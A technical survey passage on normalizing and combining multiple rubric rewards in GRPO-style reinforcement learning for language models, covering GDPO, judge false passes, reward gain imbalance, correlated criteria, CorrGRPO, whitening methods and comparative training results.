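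When the main reward is graded, the gate on the auxiliary rewards can be gradual. In Verma's *What Broke & Why*, the search agent's main reward is the F1 score, which measures overlap with the reference answer. The auxiliary rewards are multiplied by $F_1 \cdot \operatorname{sigmoid}(F_1)$, which is zero when there is no overlap and rises as the overlap increases.

A medical rubric could give credit for showing the calculation only to responses that recommend a safe dose. This would stop a dangerous answer from outranking a safe one on presentation. It would also remove any signal about the calculation from groups in which no response recommends a safe dose. If the model almost never passes the main criterion, making the rest of the rubric depend on it leaves very little to learn from.

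### Where the condition stops helping

A correctness condition separates correct responses from wrong ones, but it doesn't affect the ranking when every response is correct. The correctness scores are then constant, and the auxiliary reward determines all the advantages. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) gives a GDPO example with eight correct responses, one of which has a slightly lower length score. That response's normalized scores sum to −2.47 whether the difference is 0.5 or 0.01. In another group, with four correct responses at full length score and four wrong ones, the sum for each wrong response is −1.87. (These values use $G-1$ in the standard deviation.) A trivial difference in length can therefore be penalized more than a wrong answer on another prompt.

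Leng and colleagues trained three models on mathematics, code, instruction following and writing, with gated length rewards in all four tasks. For Qwen3-4B-Base, setting the gated rewards' weights to zero raised the average mathematics score by 7.9 points but lowered the writing score by 5.3. A weight of 0.5 raised the mathematics score far less than a weight of zero. With any positive weight, the length reward alone determines the advantages in a group whose answers are all correct.

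CONCUR adjusts the gated reward's standardized scores as little as possible to satisfy two rules. A response with a higher main score cannot get a lower auxiliary score, and in the default version, responses with a perfect main score must get equal auxiliary scores. On Qwen3-4B-Base, CONCUR raised the mathematics average from 41.3 under GDPO to 48.8, and the writing average from 62.3 to 68.6.

The second rule accounts for the gain in mathematics, where every correct answer has a perfect main score. It also removes all pressure to choose the shorter of two correct answers, though that pressure is usually the reason for including a length reward.

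## Criteria with little spread, and grader noise

Normalizing each criterion separately gives a rare pass a large coefficient. This lets the policy learn from a correct response it seldom produces, but if the judge passed the response by mistake, an equally large update reinforces a response that didn't meet the criterion.

### One false pass in a group of eight

Suppose only one of $G$ responses passes a criterion. The mean is $1/G$ and the spread is $\sqrt{G-1}/G$, so the standardized score of the pass is

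$$\frac{1-1/G}{\sqrt{G-1}/G} = \sqrt{G-1}$$

A lone pass gets a standardized score of 2.65 in a group of eight, 3.87 in a group of 16 and 7.94 in a group of 64, the highest score possible for each group size. The formula uses only the verdicts, so the score is the same whether the pass is correct or a grader error.

To compare this with a summed reward, take a rubric of ten equally weighted criteria and a group of eight responses. Nine of the criteria have four passes each, and the responses pass 7, 6, 5, 5, 4, 4, 3 and 2 of these nine. All eight responses fail the tenth criterion, but the judge mistakenly passes one of the two responses that passed four of the other nine.

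| | Summed reward | Decoupled normalization |
|---|---|---|
| That response without the slip | $(4-4.5)/1.50 = -0.33$ | $-1/3 = -0.33$ |
| That response with the slip | $(5-4.63)/1.49 = +0.25$ | $(-1+2.65)/3 = +0.55$ |
| A response with five real passes | $(5-4.63)/1.49 = +0.25$ | $(1-0.38)/3 = +0.21$ |

(The decoupled column assumes that GDPO's batch step divides by 3, the standard deviation of this group's sums before the slip.)

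The slip raises the response's advantage by 0.58 under the summed reward and by 0.88 under decoupled normalization. The response then ties with those that have five real passes under the summed reward, but it ranks ahead of them under decoupled normalization because the coefficient there is 3.02 for the lone pass and 2.00 for a pass on any of the other nine criteria.

A summed reward offers this protection only when other criteria vary too. If all eight responses had otherwise earned the same total, the slip would cause the only variation in the group, and GRPO would give the response an advantage of 2.65. GDPO, with the same batch divisor of 3, would give it 0.88.

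### How often judges slip

*RAR^2* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts of four judge models with those of human experts on finance and law tasks. Depending on the judge, 14% to 22% of the verdicts were passes where the experts gave a fail.

At the 14% false-pass rate, if mistakes are independent, 70% of groups of eight in which every response fails a criterion would contain at least one pass. If 5% of responses actually satisfy the criterion and the judge recognizes all of them, 73% of the passes would be false. These figures are rough because the error rates are averages over many criteria. A judge probably makes fewer mistakes on a criterion that most responses obviously fail.

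### An error floor for the gradient

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, prove a general result about noise and small spreads. They write the reward as a mean that depends on the response plus noise, which averages zero for every response and has variance $\tau^2$. GRPO divides the reward by $\sigma_R$, so the noise in the advantage has variance $\tau^2/\sigma_R^2$. Each response's noise multiplies its own gradient term, and averaging over $G$ responses divides the resulting variance by $G$. The expected squared error of the gradient estimate is therefore at least

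$$\frac{1}{G}\cdot\frac{\tau^2}{\sigma_R^2}\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\rVert^2$$

For a given amount of noise, this floor is inversely proportional to the reward variance, so halving the standard deviation of the reward quadruples the floor. This growth is limited because $\tau^2/\sigma_R^2$, the share of the reward variance that is noise, cannot exceed 1.

The proof covers a single reward. The same algebra works for criterion $k$ with its own $\tau_k$ and $\sigma_k$, but the assumptions fit a rubric less well:

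- The noise must average zero for every response. On a response that really fails, a pass/fail judge can only err upward. We could treat the judge's own probability of passing the response as the true score, but consistent mistakes would then count as signal.
- The noise variance must be the same for every response to a prompt, although a judge wavers more on borderline responses than on clear ones.
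- Adding up the floors of several criteria requires uncorrelated errors. That is doubtful when one judge reply scores the whole rubric.
- The proof divides by the true spread, while training uses an estimate from a handful of responses.

If we accept these assumptions, the two methods are easy to compare. Take criteria that are uncorrelated and have equal weights, and call $n_k = \tau_k^2/\sigma_k^2$ the noise share of criterion $k$. The noise share of the summed reward is

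$$\frac{\sum_k \tau_k^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2} = \frac{\sum_k \sigma_k^2\, n_k}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}$$

which is an average of the $n_k$ weighted by variance. Under decoupled normalization it is the plain average. Decoupling therefore makes the signal noisier if the criteria with little spread tend to have the higher noise shares. It makes the signal cleaner in the opposite case, such as the MO-GRPO bandit, where the reward with the largest spread was almost pure noise.

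Bhattarai and colleagues give a related argument for rubrics with many criteria. If judge errors are independent and equally large, a weighted average divides their variance by $(\sum_k w_k)^2/\sum_k w_k^2$. This divisor is 10 for ten equal criteria and 6.4 for the seven weighted criteria of the bicarbonate rubric. They offer the argument only as a heuristic. Averaging also shrinks the real differences between responses, unless a response that does well on one criterion tends to do well on the others.

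### Reward gain

The spread of scores on a criterion reflects both real differences between responses and grader noise. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) separate the two in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, using data labeled for whether each response really satisfies each criterion. Their judge gives a continuous score, the log-probability of "Yes" minus the log-probability of "No".

Write $Y_{k,i}=1$ if response $i$ really satisfies criterion $k$, and 0 otherwise. The reward gain $\Delta_k$ is the judge's average score for the responses that satisfy the criterion minus its average score for those that do not. Every score then splits into three parts:

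$$r_{k,i} = a_k + \Delta_k Y_{k,i} + \varepsilon_{k,i}$$

Here $a_k$ is the average score of the responses that fail, and the residual $\varepsilon_{k,i}$ is the rest. Satisfying criterion $k$ adds $\Delta_k$ to the total on average, so criteria with a high gain count for more even if all the stated weights are equal. Fan and colleagues call this reward gain imbalance. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the gains on PointRubric, a dataset with a label for each criterion, had a mean of 22 and a standard deviation of about 9.

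A pass/fail judge's gain on a criterion is its pass rate on responses that meet the criterion minus its pass rate on responses that don't. A perfect judge has a gain of 1 on every criterion.

Now compare two responses, $i$ and $j$, on $K$ equally weighted criteria. Let $S_i$ be the number of criteria that response $i$ really satisfies, and $\bar\Delta$ the average gain. The difference between their average scores is exactly

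$$\underbrace{\frac{\bar\Delta\,(S_i-S_j)}{K}}_{\text{base signal}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k(\Delta_k-\bar\Delta)(Y_{k,i}-Y_{k,j})}_{\text{gain imbalance}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k(\varepsilon_{k,i}-\varepsilon_{k,j})}_{\text{residual}}$$

The base signal favors the response that satisfies more criteria, as long as the average gain is positive. The gain imbalance and the residual can strengthen or weaken that preference. Suppose three criteria have gains of 30, 20 and 10. Response $i$ satisfies the second and third, and response $j$ satisfies only the first. The base signal is +6.67 and the gain imbalance is −6.67, so they cancel and the residual alone determines which response ranks higher.

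Mistral-7B's scores on PointRubric ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when the gain imbalance was positive, but only 86.4% when it was negative.

### Equalizing the gains

To fix this, Fan and colleagues gave every criterion the same gain by subtracting $a_k$ from each score and dividing by $\Delta_k$, both computed from the labels. They then measured how often the total ordered a whole group correctly, meaning that a response that satisfied more criteria always scored higher. Besides PointRubric, they used RubricHub-6, which has six responses per prompt, 16 criteria and labels from a model-based review. The table gives the percentage of correctly ordered groups before and after equalizing the gains.

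| Judge | Dataset | Continuous scores | Pass/fail verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | PointRubric | 75.30 → 70.26 | 31.41 → 30.70 |
| Mistral-7B | RubricHub-6 | 14.87 → 12.39 | 2.30 → 3.01 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PointRubric | 84.89 → 79.14 | 62.83 → 62.11 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | RubricHub-6 | 36.99 → 21.95 | 17.17 → 17.88 |

Equalizing made the continuous scores worse in all four cases, even though it used the labels. Dividing by $\Delta_k$ removes the gain imbalance but also divides the residual by $\Delta_k$. The residual grows most for criteria on which the judge barely separates good responses from bad ones, because their gain is small.

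Pass/fail verdicts are an exception, with changes of about 0.7 points in either direction. The rise on RubricHub-6 is four groups out of 565. Pass/fail totals contain many ties, and a tie counts as an error when one response really satisfies more criteria. Unequal rescaling breaks some of those ties correctly, which probably offsets the damage from larger residuals.

### Dividing by the gain and dividing by the spread

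Decoupled normalization divides by $\sigma_k$, not by $\Delta_k$. If a share $p_k$ of the group satisfies criterion $k$, the two are related by

$$\sigma_k^2 = \Delta_k^2\,p_k(1-p_k) + \operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon_k)$$

The harm is limited because the spread includes the residual. As the gain approaches zero, a residual divided by $\Delta_k$ grows without bound, while a standardized score still has a variance of 1.

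The table shows the size of the difference for two criteria, a reliable one with a gain of 20 and an unreliable one with a gain of 2. Both have residuals with a standard deviation of 3, and half the group satisfies each. For two responses that differ on only one criterion, the table gives the expected gap between their totals divided by the standard deviation of the residual noise in that gap, assuming independent residuals.

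| Aggregation | Differ on the reliable criterion | Differ on the unreliable criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | 3.33 | 0.33 |
| Divided by spread | 1.37 | 0.45 |
| Divided by gain | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Both divisions make the total much worse at detecting the reliable criterion and slightly better at detecting the unreliable one, though dividing by the spread does less harm. Neither can improve the ratio of gain to residual within a criterion, because each scales the gain and the residual by the same factor. This part of the result also applies to decoupled normalization, at least for continuous scores.

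The experiment does not test whether rare passes should get more weight. With a perfect pass/fail judge, all gains are already equal, so equalizing them changes nothing, but dividing by the spread would still give rarer passes more weight.

### Clipping extreme scores

Fan and colleagues propose limiting each criterion's influence without equalizing it. Their method, Dual-Center Clipping (DCC), pools all the judge's scores for a group, across responses and criteria. It sorts the scores and splits them into a low and a high cluster at the point that minimizes the total distance between the scores and their cluster's median. It then raises scores below the lower median to that median, reduces scores above the upper median to that median, and leaves the rest unchanged. A response's reward is the weighted average of its clipped scores.

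With $K$ equally weighted criteria, each criterion can then change the gap between two responses by at most $1/K$ of the distance between the medians. DCC does not require labels.

DCC ordered more groups correctly than the raw scores in all four settings, with gains of 0.5 to 5.1 percentage points. In the groups where the gains could be computed for every criterion, it corrected the order of 74 pairs and made the order of 35 others wrong. Clipping only the high scores worked about as well, ordering 1,004 of 1,964 groups correctly, compared with 1,007 for DCC. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from limiting how much one very high score can raise a response's total.

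Fan and colleagues also used DCC as the reward for GRPO. They trained Mistral-7B on writing prompts with 31 or 32 criteria each, using eight responses per prompt and three random seeds. On WritingBench, where scores run from 10 to 100, the untrained model scored 43.32. Training on the raw scores raised this to 45.83, while training on DCC rewards instead raised it to 52.24. The standard deviations across seeds were below 0.5, so seed noise does not explain the gap between the two methods.

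The experiment did not include decoupled normalization as a baseline, so it cannot show which method is better. DCC also has nothing to clip when the judge returns only pass or fail, because the two medians are then 0 and 1.

### When a rare pass is the only evidence

The case for decoupling is that some criteria rarely produce more than one pass per group. If the policy satisfies a criterion 5% of the time, about 34% of groups of eight contain a real pass, and 83% of those contain exactly one. A method that downweights lone passes would therefore downweight most of what the policy could learn about that criterion. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) argues along these lines that summing many criteria dilutes the signal for a model's weak capabilities.

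A small spread in continuous scores can also hide real differences between responses. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, train vision-language models partly on how closely a transcription matches the correct text. A response with one mistake and a response with ten can both score above 0.9, so a sum barely distinguishes them. A program computes the score from text that a language model extracts, so the comparison itself adds no noise and magnifying the difference is safer. A gap of the same size in a judge model's scores would be much weaker evidence of a real difference.

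### Guards in use

The most common safeguard is a small constant in the denominator. The formula printed in *GDPO* has one only in the batch step, but Kim and colleagues and *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* also include one when normalizing each reward. This constant is far too small to reduce the score of a false pass.

Huang and colleagues use stricter rules in groups of eight. A criterion counts only if its spread exceeds 5% of the score range, at least six of its scores are valid, and its preset reliability is at least 0.8. They also clip standardized scores to between −5 and 5, and they do not redistribute an excluded criterion's weight to the others.

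Most of these rules cannot catch a lone false pass. The spread rule excludes a single deviating response only if it deviates by less than about 15% of the range, and a pass/fail error deviates by the full range. Clipping never applies in a group of eight, because no standardized score exceeds 2.65, and it would limit lone passes only in groups of more than 26. The reliability rule could help, but every criterion in the experiments' science rubrics had a reliability of 1.

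Yu and colleagues set a different kind of limit by stretching each criterion's scores so that the lowest and highest in the group reach fixed endpoints. The endpoints are 0 and 1 if the group has scores on both sides of a threshold, 0 and 0.5 if every score is below it, and 0.5 and 1 if every score is above it. This prevents the best response from getting full credit when the whole group scored below the threshold, but a tiny difference in scores can still become half a point.

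Yin and colleagues address judge noise more directly by collecting five verdicts from the judge on every response. With only one verdict per response, real differences between responses can't be told apart from judging errors, since both make the scores vary. Repeated verdicts separate variation between responses from variation among verdicts on the same response. Their gate keeps a criterion if there is at least a 55% probability that real differences account for half or more of the variance in the responses' average verdicts. This condition does not depend on the pass rate, so a criterion that few responses pass can still be kept if the judge's verdicts are consistent. The gate also keeps criteria with very large weights and those with too little evidence to decide.

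They use the gate with a summed reward, but one could use the same test to choose which criteria to standardize. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 46.2% without the gate and 49.7% with it. Raising the required probability to 70% removed about a quarter of the criteria and lowered the score to 44.6%, so the stricter gate must have removed useful criteria along with noisy ones.

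A consistent judge can also be inaccurate, because it can repeat the same mistake. When Yin and colleagues made their judge more consistent by removing the randomness from its sampling, its agreement with experts fell by more than 15%.

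## Correlated and overlapping criteria

Separate normalization treats each criterion on its own, so it doesn't correct for criteria that reward the same thing. Three criteria in the bicarbonate rubric overlap: applying the standard formula, showing the calculation, and using the patient's weight and blood values. A response that writes out the formula with the patient's numbers passes all three and earns 2.4 points, even if it then recommends giving the full 780 milliequivalents at once. A response that recommends the safe first dose and explains why doctors begin with a partial correction earns 1.7. The pitfall criterion, worth 0.9, may put the safe response ahead by 0.2 points.

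*Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives a similar case. One response explains the benefits and drawbacks of longer hours. A less informative response scores higher because its recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria.

### How shared content adds up

Standardizing a criterion changes its mean and spread but not its correlation with other criteria. Write $\rho_{jk}$ for the correlation between criteria $j$ and $k$ within the group. MO-GRPO's Theorem 2 used the covariance between one standardized criterion and the unweighted sum of all of them. Olaleye and colleagues give the version with stated weights, where $D$ is GDPO's sum:

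$$\operatorname{Cov}(D, z_k) = w_k + \sum_{j\neq k} w_j\,\rho_{jk}$$

A criterion's influence includes part of the weight of every criterion positively correlated with it. In the extreme case, three exact copies of one criterion add $3z$ to the sum, while an independent criterion of the same weight adds only its own $z$. The copies then account for 90% of the variance of the summed advantages.

A less extreme case has three criteria of weight 1, where A and B have a correlation of 0.9 and C is independent of both. Their covariances with the sum are 1.9 for A, 1.9 for B and 1 for C, so the sum has a variance of 4.8. A and B together contribute 3.8 of that, or 79%. If the rubric's author had written A and B as one criterion of weight 1, it would contribute 50%.

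A summed reward gives the same shares if the three criteria have equal spreads, so separate normalization neither causes double counting nor cures it.

### Correlation under a summed reward

Correlation has a second effect in GRPO, through the standard deviation of the totals. The variance of a total is the sum of all the pairwise covariances:

$$\sigma_R^2 = \sum_k w_k^2\sigma_k^2 + 2\sum_{j<k} w_j w_k\,\sigma_j\sigma_k\,\rho_{jk}$$

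Positive correlations between criteria increase $\sigma_R$, which shrinks the advantage for a given lead over the group's average, and negative correlations do the opposite. The table shows three groups of eight responses. In each group, half the responses pass criterion A and half pass criterion C, and both criteria have a weight of 1.

| Correlation | Pass both | Pass only A | Pass only C | Pass neither | $\sigma_R$ | Advantage for passing both |
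|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1.00 | +1.00 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.71 | +1.41 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 | +2.00 |

A response that passes both criteria is one point above the average in every row, but its advantage doubles from the top row to the bottom. The advantages have a standard deviation of 1 in all three groups, so the groups differ in how much advantage each point gives.

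This adjustment rescales the whole group, so it does not correct double counting. A criterion counted twice in the total still has twice the influence of one counted once.

### CorrGRPO

Hu and colleagues start from this view of GRPO and object that large-scale rewards dominate the covariances. In their example, two rewards have a correlation of 0.98, and a third has a correlation of 0.11 with each of them. The third varies on a much larger scale, and its variance alone makes up 91% of $\sigma_R^2$, so the strong correlation between the other two hardly affects the divisor.

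CorrGRPO (September 2026) therefore uses correlations in the divisor instead:

$$A_i = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,(r_{k,i}-\mu_k)}{\sqrt{\sum_j\sum_k \rho_{jk}}+\epsilon}$$

The double sum includes each varying criterion's correlation with itself, which is 1. Criteria that do not vary contribute zero.

The method differs from GRPO only in its divisor, so it changes how much a group counts in the batch but not the relative weights of the criteria. Hu and colleagues point out that duplicating a reward does not double the advantage. This is true when there is no other reward, but it is already true of GRPO. If another criterion also varies, the duplicated one counts twice under both methods.

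CorrGRPO does repair a different fault of GRPO, which cancels a criterion's weight when only that criterion varies in a group. In that case, CorrGRPO's denominator is 1 and the advantage is $w_k(r_{k,i}-\mu_k)$, so a small stated weight still produces a small update. CorrGRPO's good results in coding may owe as much to this as to its treatment of correlation.

In one of the paper's training runs, the effect of correlation looks small. The model earned one reward for programs that ran without errors and another for programs that passed every test. Once the share that ran had settled at around 94%, the share that passed rose from 36% to 54%. For two pass/fail criteria where passing one requires passing the other, the correlation follows from the pass rates:

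$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{p_{\text{pass}}\,(1-p_{\text{run}})}{p_{\text{run}}\,(1-p_{\text{pass}})}}$$

With these averages, $\rho$ rises from 0.19 to 0.27, which shrinks the advantages by about 3%. (Individual groups will differ from the averages.)

The formula can also produce very large advantages when two criteria are perfectly negatively correlated. Suppose only two criteria vary, with weights 1.0 and 0.7, and every response passes exactly one of them. Their correlation is −1, so the correlations sum to zero, but the numerator isn't zero because the weights differ. With the constant in the paper's code, the divisor is 0.001. If half the group passes each criterion, the advantages are ±150, compared with ±1 under GRPO.

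### Whitening

The method that Olaleye and colleagues propose, WAS-PO (November 2026), does change the relative weights. It computes advantages in four steps:

1. Standardize each reward over the whole batch.
2. Estimate the matrix $\Sigma$ of correlations between the rewards, using a running average over past batches.
3. Multiply each response's vector of standardized rewards by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$. This is called whitening, and it produces components that are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1.
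4. Add the components with the stated weights, and standardize the result over the batch.

Many matrices would remove the correlations, but $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ keeps the components closest to the original rewards, so it still makes sense to call one "accuracy" and another "format".

The argument for whitening concerns effective weights. If $z$ is the vector of standardized rewards and $\tilde z = \Sigma^{-1/2}z$ the vector of components, then

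$$w^\top z = (\Sigma^{1/2}w)^\top \tilde z$$

An ordinary weighted sum therefore gives the components the weights $\Sigma^{1/2}w$ instead of $w$. For A, B and C above, those weights are 1.38, 1.38 and 1. Whitening restores the weights to 1, 1 and 1, which is the same as multiplying the standardized scores by 0.73, 0.73 and 1.

As Olaleye and colleagues acknowledge, whitening is a correction only if the rubric's author meant to weight the uncorrelated components rather than raw points. A clinician is very unlikely to have meant that. Whitening also removes only part of the double counting. A and B still supply two of the three components, so their share of the variance falls from 79% to 67% rather than to 50%.

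### When whitening reverses a reward

For two rewards with weights $a \ge b$, whitening multiplies the standardized scores by

$$v_{1,2} = \frac{a+b}{2\sqrt{1+\rho}} \pm \frac{a-b}{2\sqrt{1-\rho}}$$

with the plus sign for the heavier reward. The left-hand term acts on what the two rewards share, and the right-hand term on how they differ. As the rewards become more alike, their difference gets smaller, and whitening magnifies it to keep its variance up. The coefficient on the lighter reward becomes negative when

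$$\rho > \frac{2ab}{a^2+b^2}$$

With weights of 1.0 and 0.3, the threshold correlation is 0.55. At a correlation of 0.98, the coefficients are 2.94 for the heavier reward and −2.01 for the lighter one, so the update favors responses that earn the heavier reward without the lighter one. Neither GRPO nor GDPO can produce such an update.

With the weights in *Rubrics as Rewards*, the threshold would be 0.55 for a pair of essential and optional criteria and 0.94 for a pair of essential and important criteria (weighted 1.0 and 0.7).

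Whitening can give a negative coefficient to one of three equally weighted rewards, though this never happens with only two. Suppose A, which might be a criterion for overall quality, has the same correlation with B and with C, while B and C are uncorrelated. A's coefficient becomes negative once that correlation exceeds two thirds. At 0.7, the coefficients are −1.21 for A and 2.07 for each of the others.

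### Training with WAS-PO

Olaleye and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to call software tools, with four responses to each prompt. They started with a reward for accuracy (weight 1.0), then added rewards for format (0.5), length (0.3) and structure (0.2), in that order. The added rewards were zero unless accuracy was positive, which produced most of the correlation between rewards. Training reward is the weighted total averaged over all 500 steps, so it is comparable only within a row.

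| Rewards | Training reward: GRPO / GDPO / WAS-PO | Held-out accuracy: GRPO / GDPO / WAS-PO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.986 / 0.985 / 0.970 | 0.479 / 0.474 / 0.457 |
| 3 | 1.013 / 1.089 / 1.130 | 0.397 / 0.446 / 0.438 |
| 4 | 1.116 / 1.257 / 1.306 | 0.519 / 0.516 / 0.486 |

With three or four rewards, WAS-PO earned a higher training reward than GDPO in all ten paired runs, by just under 4% on average. However, its accuracy on held-out prompts was slightly lower than GDPO's with three rewards, a difference that could be chance, and 0.03 lower with four, where the paper reports scores for only two seeds. With two rewards, WAS-PO earned a lower training reward than GDPO in all seven runs.

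Even the gain in training reward may not come from whitening. WAS-PO also standardizes over the batch, while GDPO standardizes within each prompt's group. Suppose all four responses to a prompt earn the format reward and differ slightly in length. GDPO scales those small length differences up to unit variance, while WAS-PO divides them by the batch's much larger spread, so they stay small. Olaleye and colleagues list this difference in standardization as one of several possible explanations for the gain.

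A version with batch statistics and no whitening was tested only with two rewards and three seeds. It scored 0.965, compared with 0.972 for WAS-PO and 0.986 for GDPO on the same seeds. Batch statistics therefore probably caused WAS-PO's deficit with two rewards. Nobody has run the same control with three or four rewards, so the source of WAS-PO's gain there is unknown.

The clearest result is a failure of WAS-PO on grade-school mathematics. A correct answer received a reward of 1.0, plus 0.3 if it was in the requested format. The two rewards had a correlation of about 0.98 early in training, far above the threshold of 0.55. Under WAS-PO, the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy rose from 0.68 to 0.81. Under GDPO, both reached 0.86.

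Dropping the format didn't lower the model's accuracy, because the grader took the last number in a response if it found no boxed answer. By step 50, the format reward had already fallen to 0.28 and the actual correlation to about 0.41, which is below the threshold. But WAS-PO's running average still included the early batches, so it was unlikely to have fallen below 0.55 before step 58.

High correlation did not always cause this collapse. In the tool-calling runs with three and four rewards, the estimated correlation between format and length sometimes reached 1.000. But among responses that earned any length reward, that reward varied only between 0.61 and about 0.76, so the policy had little room to lower it. Olaleye and colleagues advise merging near-duplicate rewards instead of whitening them. They also warn against whitening a safety reward unless its coefficient cannot become negative.

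### Other corrections for overlap

Bai, Liu and colleagues had used the same kind of whitening six months earlier to train Meituan's LongCat-Flash model (*Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, 2026). In a test on a smaller model, adding only the whitening step to GDPO raised five of seven benchmark scores. Instruction following improved the most, from 78.6 to 81.3.

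Less double counting probably doesn't explain these gains. The rewards had equal weights, and three of the four training tasks used only two rewards. For those tasks, the formula above gives both rewards the same coefficient, $1/\sqrt{1+\rho}$, as long as their normalized scores have equal variance. Whitening then changes how much a task counts in the batch but not the balance between its two rewards.

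*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) handles overlap within the rubric by grouping related criteria into broad dimensions, such as factual reliability. Each dimension gets one normalized score, so several criteria on the same dimension together count once. The paper then adds a reward model that predicts human preferences and partly duplicates the rubric.

Cholesky whitening is meant to avoid rewarding the same thing twice. It takes the rewards in a fixed order, with the preference score last, and keeps only the part of each that can't be predicted from the earlier ones. On Arena-Hard, a test of chat quality, the model averaged 77.1 late in training with the preference reward alone, 78.1 with both reward sources normalized separately, and 79.6 with whitening.

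Cholesky whitening can also reverse the sign of a reward. With a single rubric dimension and equal weights, the coefficient on that dimension is $1-\rho/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where $\rho$ is its correlation with the preference score. The coefficient is negative when $\rho$ exceeds 0.71, so the reversal occurs when the preference model agrees closely with the rubric.

A simpler rule avoids negative weights. *MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) multiplies a criterion's spread by $\sum_{j\neq k}(1-\rho_{jk})$, which shrinks as the criterion becomes more redundant, and then mixes the result with the rubric author's weights. The full method averaged 63.0 on four benchmarks, compared with 61.5 for a weighting rule that ignored correlations and 60.2 for the rubric author's weights alone. The rule that ignored correlations also measured spread differently, so the 1.5-point gap does not isolate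 the effect of accounting for correlations.

For A, B and C, assuming equal spreads, the corrections compare as follows. (The *MatrixReward* row leaves out the mixing with the author's weights.)

| Rule | Coefficient on A and on B | Coefficient on C | Share of A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate normalization | 1 | 1 | 79% |
| Whitening with $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ | 0.73 | 1 | 67% |
| *MatrixReward* weights | 0.55 | 1 | 53% |
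| Merging A and B, then normalizing | 0.51 | 1 | 50% |

The rules that discount correlation all wrongly leave a criterion at full weight if the judge scores it at random, because random scores are uncorrelated with the scores on other criteria and so look like new information.

### Error or emphasis

Discounting overlap is most justified when criteria serve as evidence about a hidden quality. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a physician who should not treat two raised blood markers as independent evidence when both signal inflammation. They tested whitened weights on rubrics for comparing two responses. On about 10,000 human preferences, a GPT-4o judge chose the preferred response 71.2% of the time with equal weights, 72.6% with weights chosen by a language model, and 73.7% with whitened weights.

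But a rubric can also list qualities that are valuable in themselves. A patient benefits from a safe dose and also from an explanation of it. Even if the same responses tend to provide both, that is no reason to reduce the reward for either.

Some repetition is deliberate, or at least informative. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) has a language model write criteria from several roles' perspectives and removes only exact duplicates. It keeps similar criteria from different roles on the grounds that independent agreement can signal importance. By contrast, *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) counts a criterion as redundant if removing it would change only how points are allocated and not what the rubric evaluates. It exempts prerequisites, so valid JSON and the presence of the required keys are separate checks, even though a response can't pass the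 second without passing the first.

We can't apply that test with a correlation matrix, because the correlations change as the policy improves. Suppose eight of the 16 programs in a group compile, and two of those also pass the tests. The correlation between compiling and passing is 0.38. If the policy improves so that seven of the eight pass, the correlation rises to 0.88, though the criteria haven't changed. The correlations therefore depend on the policy that writes the responses as well as on the rubric, whereas Shen, Qiu and colleagues treat them as an intrinsic property of the rubric. A method that gives correlated criteria less weight would reduce the weight on passing the tests just as the model was learning to pass them.

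The judge can also create correlation by letting a general impression influence every score, which psychologists call a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found that five of 12 judge models exceeded the human baseline for halo by the margin set in advance. It also found halo hard to measure, since estimates for the same human raters ranged from near zero to 0.59 depending on the calibration. Correlation caused by halo is a scoring error that can occur even when the criteria are distinct, so merging them would be the wrong remedy.

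Looking for overlap in the wording of the criteria is therefore safer than looking for it in their scores. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out criteria during training to discourage reward hacking. It groups criteria with similar text and drops each group as a block. If each criterion instead had an independent 30% chance of being dropped, a requirement that appears in three criteria would be removed completely only 2.7% of the time.

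A clinician could read the bicarbonate rubric's three calculation criteria and decide whether they deserve 2.4 points in total. If they don't, merging them or lowering their weights before training fixes the problem under either normalization method.

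## What head-to-head training runs have found

The published comparisons of summed rewards with GDPO or similar methods use two to seven rewards and models with at most 7 billion parameters. GDPO outperformed summed rewards in most of the comparisons in the *GDPO* paper. Results from other groups range from a large gain to a clear loss.

### Tool calling and the scale of the rewards

The NVIDIA team trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, to answer requests by calling software tools. Each response earned two equally weighted rewards. The format reward was 1 if the response had the required structure and 0 otherwise. The correctness reward, which ranged from −3 to 3, measured how well the tool names and parameters matched a reference. Training lasted 100 steps with four responses per prompt, and the team repeated each run five times. The hyperparameters came from an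 existing GRPO recipe for the same task, which if anything favors the baseline.

The table gives averages over the five runs on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a separate benchmark.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | none | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| | GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| | GRPO without the division | 29.26% | 0% |
| | GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3B | none | 31.90% | 58.37% |
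| | GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| | GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both measures at both sizes, although its lead in format shrank from 4.3 points on the smaller model to 0.6 on the larger. *GDPO* reports repeated runs only for this experiment. The paper plots the variation in training rewards but gives no error bars for the benchmark scores.

GRPO without division by the standard deviation never learned the format. Its correctness reward during training was higher than GRPO's and about as high as GDPO's, but its benchmark accuracy was lower than GRPO's.

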